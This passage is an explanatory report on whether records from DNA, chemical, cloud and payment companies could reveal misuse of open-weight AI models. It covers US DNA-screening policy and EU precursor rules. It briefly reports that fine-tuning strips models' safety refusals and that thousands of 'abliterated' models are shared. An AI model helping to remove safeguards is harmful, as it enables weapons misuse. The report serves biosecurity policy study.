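# Records of DNA synthesis companies, chemical suppliers, cloud providers and payment firms as evidence of open-model misuse

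## Why look for open-model misuse in other companies' records?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to a question. Meta, Google and OpenAI have published weights for some of their models, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot now supply many of the most popular open-weight models. Hosted, or closed-weight, models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on the developer's own servers, and customers use them over the internet.

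A developer that hosts its own model can read what people ask it and report what it finds to the authorities. Once the weights are public, people can run the model themselves, and the developer can't see what they ask. But to do harm with a model's advice, someone has to act on it, which usually means buying or renting things from companies that keep records. DNA synthesis companies make genetic material to order, chemical suppliers sell reagents, cloud providers rent out GPUs (the processors on which AI models run), and banks and payment processors move the money. Each is a chokepoint, a supplier or service that many routes to harm must pass through, and what it stores about an order, a customer or a payment is a chokepoint record. Could a government learn from such records that people are trying to use an open model's help to cause harm?

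### What the developer stops seeing

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an assessment with advisers from 30 countries, puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, with the gap shrinking. It also describes how easily people can change an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts, but the same procedure can remove a model's refusals. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge in a way that survives fine-tuning, but according to the report, others have reversed this with fewer than 100 training examples.

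Most people who want an altered model don't have to make it themselves. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which is jargon for a model whose refusals someone has removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That figure counts uploads and doesn't show who runs the models or what they use them for.

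*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of what a developer can no longer do after releasing a model's weights. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote it with Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), a Chinese developer that publishes frontier weights itself. According to the framework, the developer cannot monitor deployments, notice patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse back to its source. It also cannot force a fix, since an update works only if the people running copies choose to install it.

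A company that hosts a model can see how people use it. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). It banned the accounts involved and shared findings with governments where it thought that appropriate. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that in one case a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work on bird flu. Anthropic could judge that this project was still at an early planning stage. It also counted about 35 separate research efforts of possible concern in 30 days of activity (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). No developer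 could make such a count for a model people run on their own machines.

The host's view has limits too. Anthropic had the scientists' messages and still said it could not assert that they intended harm. A host may also know little about who its users are. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. This was a crude measure, but a developer of open weights could not have taken it.

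Some use of open models is visible to the companies that host them. Any company with servers can run public weights and sell access to them, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the firms that do. People who use these services leave traces with the host but not with the model's developer. It is unclear how much use happens outside these services. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of the American traffic it handled, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process), went to open-weight models. That figure covers only one company's traffic and excludes models run on private machines.

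Tse and colleagues point out, however, that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so they expect the danger from frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Anyone without enough GPUs has to rent them, which is one reason to think cloud companies might have information that the developer lacks.

### NTIA's plan: collect, evaluate, act

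Looking for evidence outside the model itself has an official precedent. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, in Executive Order 14110, to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* in July 2024. The agency concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

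So it proposed a way of finding out. In NTIA's *Recommendations*, the chapter that sets out the plan, the agency tells the government to take three steps:

1. Collect evidence, including by "monitoring specific model-based and downstream indicators of risk".
2. Evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with specified thresholds.
3. Act when a threshold is crossed, either by restricting access to weights or by some other measure.

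A model-based indicator is something an evaluator can measure on the model, such as its score on a test of hacking skill. A downstream indicator concerns what happens in the world once people have the model. NTIA wanted the government to keep a file on every risk, with one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.

The agency's examples of a "societal" indicator include the availability of physical materials that someone could combine with AI to create a threat. This is the closest it comes to chokepoint records, though a record such as a supplier's order book shows who obtained a material, not just how easy it is to get. Still, the agency's reasoning points toward using such records. It expected that intervening downstream of the weights would often be the most effective way to reduce risk, and it allowed that restricting physical materials might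 be right where open models help people make dangerous objects.

The agency made two admissions that still matter. The government did not then have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks, and evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the release of a dangerous model, which nobody can take back. Its remedy for the second problem was to watch closed models, because their current abilities are a fair guide to what open models will be able to do later. Purchase records can't give that early warning, because an order for materials comes after somebody already has the model. At best, they would show that harm was under way, in time to stop one person or revise an estimate.

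### What became of the programme

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The order that replaced it called for an AI Action Plan, and New America, a think tank, soon urged the administration to build that plan on existing foundations. The plan, released in July 2025, shifted the emphasis from monitoring open models to promoting them. FedScoop (2025) quoted its claim that open models have "geostrategic" value, and the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* highlighted its section on encouraging them.

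Part of NTIA's first step continues as tests of individual models. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint assessment of one Chinese open-weight model. It included a benchmark of how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, which is the kind of model-based indicator NTIA had in mind. Developers' own testing adds little. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models and found that only one met all four of the evaluation practices it proposes, while most met none.

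A broader federal review of frontier models began to take shape in August 2026. It is voluntary, and it reportedly excludes open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). In mid-October the government had still not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was asking which models it covered.

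In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models and found that much of this use "is hard to track". Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The committees got their information about Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere by requesting documents and briefings. One group of their recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

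Under these proposals, the government would learn which businesses depend on which models, but this would do little to help it find someone planning harm, who is unlikely to post a notice on a website. The politics don't favour stricter measures either. In December Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported that the Business Software Alliance was pressing Congress to keep open weights accessible. None of this seems to have led to a published set of downstream indicators with thresholds, which is the core of NTIA's second step.

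### Indirect signals

Developers who cannot monitor their models directly might look for signs of misuse elsewhere, and Tse and colleagues give examples. A developer can study abuse of comparable closed models and infer that people misuse open ones in similar ways. It can inspect the modified versions that others post publicly. Companies can also warn one another of risks and share incident reports.

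All of these techniques miss some misuse. Hosted-model logs only cover people who chose a service that keeps logs, and more careful misusers may avoid such services. Nobody can inspect an altered model that was never uploaded, and incident reports only cover incidents that someone has already recognised. Tse and colleagues say the techniques "do not close the visibility gap", though they can bring some classes of misuse to light. They call the monitoring of open-weight models after release "methodologically underdeveloped".

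The framework's examples do not include sales records. It does cover checks on DNA orders, but as a barrier that makes a society harder to attack, which is also how the US government treats them in its new DNA screening policy. Using the same checks as a source of evidence about AI goes a step further, though the framework lends this some support. According to the framework, once the developer no longer stands between user and model, know-your-customer checks (checking and recording who a customer is before serving them) shift to the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them. Using chokepoint records extends that shift to companies that may have nothing to do with AI.

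### One buyer, four companies

Suppose a man named Dale wants to hurt people. He downloads an open-weight model that is too large to run on his own computer, so he rents GPUs for a week to fine-tune it and ask it questions. Later he orders synthetic DNA from one company and a chemical from another. He pays for the GPUs, the DNA and the chemical with the same bank card.

| Company | What it can see | What it ordinarily cannot see |
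|---|---|---|
| Cloud GPU provider | Dale's account and billing details, which machines he rented and for how long | Which model he ran, what he asked it, what he bought elsewhere |
| DNA synthesis company | The sequence he ordered, his name and delivery address | The rented GPUs, the chemical order, any use of AI |
| Chemical supplier | The product, the amount, his name and delivery address | The rented GPUs, the DNA order, any use of AI |
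| Bank or payment processor | Who paid whom, how much and when | What was in the parcels, what the GPUs were doing |

None of the four companies has a full record of Dale's week. The bank comes closest, because every payment goes through it, but it knows the least about each purchase. The DNA company may know the exact sequence it sold, but it doesn't know about the other purchases. To connect the events of that week, somebody would have to pool the records, that is, combine them so that an investigator can search them together.

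A doctoral student writing a thesis on vaccines might rent GPUs, fine-tune the same model, order DNA and a reagent, and pay by card, all in the same week as Dale. Her purchases could leave much the same four records as his. If Dale had picked a smaller model that ran on a computer he already owned, the first row of the table would be empty.

### What a record would have to establish

Suppose an investigator does pull Dale's records together and wants to call them evidence of open-model misuse. There are three separate claims to prove.

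One is that there was an acquisition attempt: an effort to buy or rent something needed to cause harm, whether or not it succeeded. The student made the same purchases and attempted nothing. Another is that AI helped. Dale might have worked from textbooks, or used the model only to practise his Spanish. The last is that the model was an open one, since he could have put the same questions to a hosted service. Proof of one of these is not proof of the next, and the doubts multiply. In the usual notation,

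P(attempt, AI helped, open model) = P(attempt) × P(AI helped | attempt) × P(open model | attempt, AI helped)

where the bar means "given that". Put in some made-up numbers. If the investigator thinks it 50 percent likely that the purchases were an attempt, 40 percent likely that AI helped if they were, and 50 percent likely that the model was open if it did, then the whole claim has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. None of the three guesses is wild, and the result is still a claim that is probably false.

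How many of these claims matter depends on who is asking. The police need the first one, and if Dale is building a weapon, they will hardly care where he learned how. An AI company checking whether its safeguards failed needs to know whether its own model helped. A government weighing NTIA's question needs all three claims and also a comparison, because NTIA framed the issue as marginal risk, the danger that open models add beyond what closed models and other existing technology already pose.

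Records from the four kinds of company provide very uneven evidence for these claims. A DNA or chemical order can be evidence of the attempt, and a cloud account might hint at which model was used. None of the four would ordinarily record that AI had advised the customer. The DNA company Dale ordered from, for example, has his order, name and address, but no way of knowing whether he ever used a model. Anthropic had the opposite problem with its five cases, since it knew which model had helped and with what, but could not tell whether any of the scientists meant harm.

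## What do DNA synthesis companies record and report?

DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long chains of nucleotides that biologists write as strings of letters. Dale places his order by uploading one of these strings to the DNA company and paying, and later receives a small tube of DNA in the post.

This makes a DNA order more revealing of the buyer's purpose than most purchases. An order for pipettes, for example, doesn't show what the buyer will use them for. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) bases much of its argument on this point. Staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote this field guide for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. With research partners, the funder assessed more than 200 other places where a safeguard might interrupt a biological attack, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Sentinel Bio funds work on DNA screening, so it has a stake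 in that ranking.

### One order, step by step

When an order arrives, software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins to find any sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A match makes the order an alert, a transaction marked for closer review within the company. At this point the company has the order and a screening result to file with it, either no match or a match with a listed organism or toxin.

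According to IFP, DNA synthesis companies used different databases to screen orders because no government had issued a standard detailed enough to settle which sequences should raise an alert. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of DNA companies, software developers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk and hopes regulators will adopt its work. Until companies share a standard, the same order could raise an alert at one company and none at another, so a record of "no match" means only that the company's software found nothing on the list it used.

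Staff then do a know-your-customer check, which covers the customer's publications, their employer or university, and whether their name is on a sanctions list. Sequence checks are cheap, and free tools exist for them, but checking people takes labour. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, so a human check on a new customer's first order would cost 7 to 20 percent of the price. This labour has put some smaller companies off screening altogether.

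The check produces a record of who the customer claims to be and how far the company could confirm it. The person who pays for DNA may not be the person who uses it, so ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the preparedness office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), recommends that companies verify each recipient of a sequence of concern. It also recommends that everyone involved keep records when such material changes hands.

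If the software finds a match, a person takes over. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The doctoral student working on vaccines might well trigger this review, because her project could require a gene from a listed virus. She would explain the project and perhaps put the company in touch with her supervisor, while Dale would have to invent an explanation.

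This exchange may be the most useful part of the file for an investigator. The sequence shows what Dale wanted, and he gave his reasons in the emails. If he falsely claimed to work at a laboratory, the company has a record of that claim, which the investigator can check with the laboratory.

The company can then fill, delay or refuse the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes. A refused order can be evidence of an attempt to acquire the material, because the company has a record of the request and of why staff were uneasy. A shipped order leaves evidence of possession and a record of why the reviewer was satisfied. Some customers will stop replying, and the company may not be able to tell whether they had something to hide, lost a grant or bought the DNA elsewhere.

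An alert becomes a report only if someone passes it to an authority. Under the 2024 federal framework, companies were to notify the FBI or the Commerce Department of potentially illegitimate orders for sequences of concern. If the reviewer accepted the student's explanation, the alert would stay inside the company.

The last step is storage. The 2024 framework asked companies to keep purchase orders for synthetic nucleic acids for at least three years, whether or not the screening software had found a match. If the authorities later decide that a sequence is dangerous, a company can search its archive for earlier buyers. If investigators recover suspicious DNA, they can ask who ordered that sequence. IFP notes that without good records it is hard to trace misused DNA to the company that made it.

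A sequence might carry signs that AI designed it, but someone who uses AI only for advice can order a sequence that scientists published years ago.

### The framework of 2024

DNA synthesis companies were screening long before the government required it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private firms developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, a few years after scientists had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Leading DNA companies later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol based on government guidance. Gammack, whose industry runs the system, calls it useful but "largely an honor system".

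The White House tried to add pressure through research funding. Under its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, released in April 2024, scientists with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed certain practices. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) summarizes these practices as six actions. Companies had to screen orders, verify customers who ordered sequences of concern, report suspicious orders, keep records, protect their data and attest that they were doing all this. They could attest in a statement on a website or in a letter to the customer and the funding agency.

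The framework's status then remained uncertain for a long time. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. ChinaTalk says the administration "nixed" it, but in October 2026 lawyers were still preparing for one of its deadlines. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, explained that from 13 October companies would have to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

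Anyone reading records from those months has to allow for the fact that two companies acting in good faith may have had different ideas of what they were supposed to flag.

### NSTM-6

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The fullest account of it is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains research staff, adds some administrative detail.

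Under NSTM-6, people with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from an "Adherent Supplier". To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a service or tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The table compares the new policy with the old framework.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a company screens | The company's own statement | NIST verifies screeners and runs adversarial tests on screeners and suppliers; HHS, with the Agriculture Department, publishes a list of approved suppliers |
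| What counts as dangerous | A government definition that left companies to choose their databases | NIST maintains the list and the algorithm for identifying sequences of concern |
| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI; suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years, including screening records and exchanges with customers |
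| Benchtop machines | Checks on who buys them | Checks on the buyer, and the machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal life-science funding | The same |

The new reporting rule could change what the government sees more than anything else in the table. Suppose a company receives 10,000 orders, its software flags 100, and staff clear 97 after a few emails. If only the company reports, the FBI hears about three orders that experienced staff could not explain. If the screener also sends every flagged order straight to the FBI, the bureau gets 100, nearly all from people like the doctoral student. These numbers are invented, and the real effect will depend on the procedures NIST writes and on what counts as "flagged". But direct reporting would also prevent a company from keeping a worrying order quiet to protect a good customer.

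The longer storage period helps investigators who start from an event and work backwards. If someone ordered DNA in 2028 and used it in 2034, the order would still be in an eight-year archive but not a three-year one. Keeping the exchanges with customers also matters, because a purchase order alone wouldn't show how the customer had explained the order.

Benchtop synthesisers need separate rules because they print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so the buyer doesn't have to order each sequence from a synthesis company. Earlier federal guidance asked manufacturers to check buyers, for instance through verified user accounts, and to keep track of machines that might pass to new owners, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. That produces a record of who owns each machine, and NSTM-6 adds a check on what the machines print. NTI says the policy allows some offline use under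 conditions that NIST verifies. The rule applies to new machines, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that many are already in laboratories, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. Her comments appear in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a *Science* news story.

That account gives a phase-in period of 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027, which matches NTI's date of October 2027 for full force. The new records will therefore arrive unevenly for most of 2027. NIST also has to write standards, verify screeners and test suppliers during this period, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether the funding would come.

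A university that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects federal payments under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government.

The policy reaches the student through her university's funding, but it puts no obligation on private buyers like Dale, who has no federal grant to lose, or on companies that sell only to private buyers. NTI says that suppliers with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, although nothing requires them to. Whether Dale's order produces an alert, a report or an eight-year record will therefore depend on which company he chooses. This leaves a large gap in the evidence about people planning harm, because the rules are strictest for buyers who already have an institution behind them.

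### Proposals to cover everyone

Much of the industry wants Congress to close that gap. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress organised a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping across the United States. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did the Nobel laureate David Baker (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

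GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* called for records so that investigators could trace DNA to its buyer. It asked Congress to act that session and suggested that states consider their own rules based on federal and industry guidelines.

AI executives had an interest in this position, since the burden would fall mainly on DNA companies and not on their own products. The DNA companies' support is harder to explain by that kind of self-interest, though they have a commercial motive too, because a company that screens pays for the checks, loses some sales and competes with companies that don't screen. Gammack writes that a supplier that skips screening "may win the order".

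Two bills were before Congress that autumn. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis companies screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has bipartisan support. ChinaTalk describes a House bill from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan, probably the same one, as narrower than the Senate's.

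Neither bill was law when NTI published its account on 12 November. NTI urged the sponsors to merge the bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce the merged bill in 2027. NTI wants it to cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal funding, and to have NIST test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

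California's AB 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state. Gammack credits California for acting but would prefer a national law, because differing state rules would be hard to run and easy to avoid. The open letter also supports a consistent national standard, though its organisers were more willing to let states act first.

Supporters of mandatory screening often cite an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that every £1 spent on it in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits, mostly by lowering the risk of pandemics. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, expect broadly similar results in the United States. The UK estimate covers the harm that screening prevents but not the value of synthesis companies' records as evidence, so it offers little help to a government deciding how much to spend on searching them.

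Other governments are also moving toward mandatory screening. As of June 2026, IFP reported that the EU's Biotech Act, a largely deregulatory package, included synthesis screening as a core security provision. The UK had named mandatory screening as a priority in its biological security strategy, and New Zealand had introduced legislation. IFP wrote that mandates had yet to take effect.

American rules may affect some foreign suppliers. A German company told IFP that it had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers needed a supplier that screened to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening this way without a treaty. That would create more records, but they would be held abroad, where the FBI can't simply ask for them.

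### How much of the market leaves a record?

Coverage is the share of all relevant purchases that leave a record someone checks. The available figures mostly describe companies rather than purchases. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, 33 percent of them in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the EU. Up to five times as many make shorter pieces. An American law covering every domestic supplier would directly reach about 50 of the 200 gene-length companies.

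Counting the companies that screen orders can mislead in either direction. If only the two largest of ten companies screen, and they fill 80 percent of all orders, coverage is 20 percent by company and 80 percent by order. The share of orders better shows how much ordinary business leaves a screening record, but Dale could order from one of the other eight companies.

In 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that many American companies screened voluntarily, but that some in the United States and many abroad skipped screening to save money. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) also found that uptake was uneven around the world and that many suppliers in poorer countries were under no explicit mandate to screen.

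IFP has set a target in which more than 80 percent of companies screen both orders and customers by 2030. To see what that might do for evidence, suppose a buyer picks a company at random. Then

P(alert) = share of companies that screen × chance that a screening company recognises the sequence

If buyers choose companies at random, 80 percent of companies screen orders, and those companies recognise a dangerous sequence nine times in ten, the chance that an order for one triggers an alert is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. If only 20 percent screen, the chance is 18 percent. If buyers know which companies don't screen, it can be close to zero even when most companies do.

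IFP's guide describes a fuller model, built with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. It follows an imaginary attacker who may give up before ordering, may or may not meet a company that screens, and may try again after a refusal. In the model, raising screening coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieved almost nothing, but the benefits grew quickly once coverage passed 50 to 60 percent. These results depend on chosen probabilities, so they are more useful as an argument about the shape of the curve than as a forecast. The model also counts an attacker who gives up before ordering as a success for screening, although that person leaves no record for an investigator to find.

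The guide therefore warns against publishing lists of companies that screen, so that attackers can't be sure which ones do. NSTM-6 will produce such a list, however, because buyers with federal funding need to know which suppliers they may use. A careful attacker may then avoid the companies with the best records.

The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that tests have found gaps in DNA synthesis screening, including at companies that claimed to screen. It adds that tests also found gaps in screening for AI-redesigned sequences, but software makers had released fixes for that problem before the study was published.

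Flag rates are harder to establish than market shares. A company that searches a long list for loose resemblances will flag more orders than one that searches a short list for close matches, even if their customers are identical. According to IFP, companies that are too cautious lose legitimate customers, while those that are too lax risk penalties under future laws. Its guide details costs and market shares but does not give the share of orders flagged or the number of reports to the FBI. Gammack says that screening delays some orders but does not say for how long. A government would need these numbers to judge how much weight to give a single alert. A common list from NIST could at least make flag rates comparable between companies.

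### What one company tells another

Suppose the first company Dale tries turns him down. He can go to a second company, which will check his name and sequence without knowing that staff at the first spent a week failing to confirm his story. The refusal could be the most telling fact about him, but the second company has no record of it.

Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* noted that the AI Action Plan included DNA synthesis screening among its measures. The plan also called for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers. IFP reported in June 2026 that early efforts had begun on an industry-wide clearinghouse, which would let companies spot a worrying pattern across orders placed with several of them, but that much work remained. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has written a report on the idea. It is unclear whether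 any of this work grew out of the Action Plan.

In NTI's account of NSTM-6, screeners and suppliers send reports to federal authorities. If both companies reported Dale, someone at the FBI could connect his two orders by comparing the reports, but this wouldn't warn the second company in time to refuse him.

Sentinel Bio is also supporting a credential that a researcher could obtain once and then show to different DNA companies and AI platforms. Scientists now go through a separate check at each company they order from. A shared credential would save them this trouble, and the system behind it could reveal odd behaviour that no single company would notice. It might one day also link a person's DNA orders to their use of a hosted model. It would do much less for open-weight models, which people can run without showing a credential.

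Companies also need better ways to report signs of misuse to the police. The day after NSTM-6 came out, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that Sentinel Bio, a funder, was looking to develop ways to pass such signs to law enforcement, which they called an "increasingly crucial complement" to refusing orders. Sentinel Bio is also increasingly interested in combining signs of misuse from other parts of the biology supply chain, including contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

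## What do chemical suppliers record and report?

Dale's other order was for a chemical. The supplier's file, like the DNA company's, lists a product, an amount, a name and an address, but it contains nothing comparable to the DNA sequence. A gardener and a bomb-maker can buy the same nitrate fertiliser, so the product alone reveals little about the buyer. To help make up for this, laws on chemical sales limit who may buy certain substances and specify what kinds of behaviour staff should report.

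### The European Union's two lists

An explosives precursor is an ordinary chemical that people can use to make an explosive. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) names Paris, Brussels, Manchester and Lyon among the cities where terrorists used homemade explosives between 2015 and 2019. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), which has applied to sellers in the EU since February 2021, divides the chemicals into two lists.

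| | Restricted precursors | Reportable precursors |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Strong sulphuric acid | Acetone, the solvent in many nail varnish removers |
| Who may buy | Businesses and professionals; private buyers only with a licence, in countries that issue them | Anyone |
| What the seller checks | Identity, trade and intended use, or a private buyer's identity and licence | Nothing, unless something seems wrong |
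| What the seller must keep | The details of those checks, for 18 months | Nothing |
| What the seller must report | Suspicious purchases and attempts, significant losses and thefts | The same |

Dilute versions of the restricted chemicals are on open sale, but sellers must still report a suspicious purchase of one.

Suppose Dale lives in Lyon and wants a restricted precursor. France bans private possession, so a shop that follows the rules will turn him away. If he then claims to run a cleaning company, the seller has to ask for proof of identity, the company's name, address and registration number, and his intended use, and then judge whether that use fits the trade. If it doesn't, the seller may refuse the sale and must report the attempt.

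The doctoral student's university would get through the same check far more easily. The seller needn't repeat the check for a year unless an order differs significantly from earlier ones, so one statement of intended use may have to cover all the purchases in that time. The 18-month limit is short compared with the requirement in NSTM-6, under which qualifying American suppliers will have to keep their DNA records for at least eight years.

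Most of the 28 countries on the Commission's list ban private buyers outright, but Sweden issues licences for four substances and Portugal for one. An applicant must show a real need for the chemical. The authority considers whether a weaker product would do, where the applicant will store the chemical, and whether they have a criminal record anywhere in the EU. The licence file is therefore probably the fullest official record of a private chemical buyer.

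Each seller also writes the amount sold on the buyer's licence, so the licence combines purchases from several shops, which no single shop's records can do. The drawbacks for an investigator are that the buyer keeps the licence and that it covers only people who applied for permission.

### What counts as suspicious

Under the regulation, a transaction is suspicious if there are reasonable grounds, after weighing all the relevant factors, to suspect that someone intends to make explosives illegally. The regulation gives five signs to look for. The customer:

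- seems unclear about what the chemical is for;
- seems unfamiliar with that use, or can't explain it plausibly;
- wants amounts, combinations or strengths that are uncommon in legitimate use;
- won't prove their identity, address or professional status;
- insists on an unusual way to pay, such as a large amount of cash.

The law leaves the salesperson to judge whether a purchase is suspicious, though a nervous beginner who makes soap might show two of these signs and a well-prepared bomber might show none.

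Once a seller considers a transaction suspicious, they have 24 hours to report it to a national contact point that must be reachable day and night. The report must include every detail that made the seller suspicious and, "if possible", the customer's identity. The 24 hours start when the seller becomes suspicious, not at the sale, so a sale that raises no suspicion does not have to be reported.

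Reports go to the country where someone made or attempted the purchase. According to the Commission's list, Austria's contact point is in a criminal intelligence office that handles drug crime, and the tax authority and the police share the Dutch one. Germany has 16, one for each state. If Dale tried a shop in Cologne and then one in Vienna, the two reports would go to offices in different countries. The regulation requires the Commission to issue guidelines on exchanging information across borders but does not create a common database.

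### Online marketplaces

Online marketplaces, which let other companies sell to the public, must tell their sellers about the rules, help them carry out the checks on restricted chemicals, have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions, and report those transactions within the same 24-hour limit.

A marketplace could be better able than any one seller to notice a worrying pattern. If Dale bought three chemicals from three sellers through one account, each seller would know about one sale, while the marketplace could see all three. The regulation lists "combinations" among its warning signs, and the marketplace could find this one by searching its own data. But the 18-month recordkeeping duty falls on the sellers. What the marketplace keeps, and for how long, depends on other laws and its own business needs.

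Draft EU rules would require online marketplaces to verify sellers' authorisations before their listings for drug precursors, chemicals that people can use to make illegal drugs, go live. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two European Parliament committees backed the rules in November by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions. The checks would produce better records of sellers, though not necessarily of their customers.

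### The register that Europe dropped

Earlier EU rules allowed countries to let members of the public buy some precursors if the seller registered the sale. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018) argued that this had failed because registration "does not deter or prevent criminals" from buying precursors. It also cited reports of criminals buying in countries with looser rules, or online, where sellers did not always apply the regulation.

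This was a reasonable argument about prevention, but a register can be useful as evidence even if it deters nobody, because police could search it for recent buyers after a bombing. An outright ban leaves fewer lawful private purchases to record. A buyer who poses as a business to get around the ban leaves those details in a seller's file for 18 months, but one who finds a seller that ignores the rules may leave no record. The current law may therefore make bombs harder to build while leaving investigators with less to search afterwards.

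### Britain includes poisons

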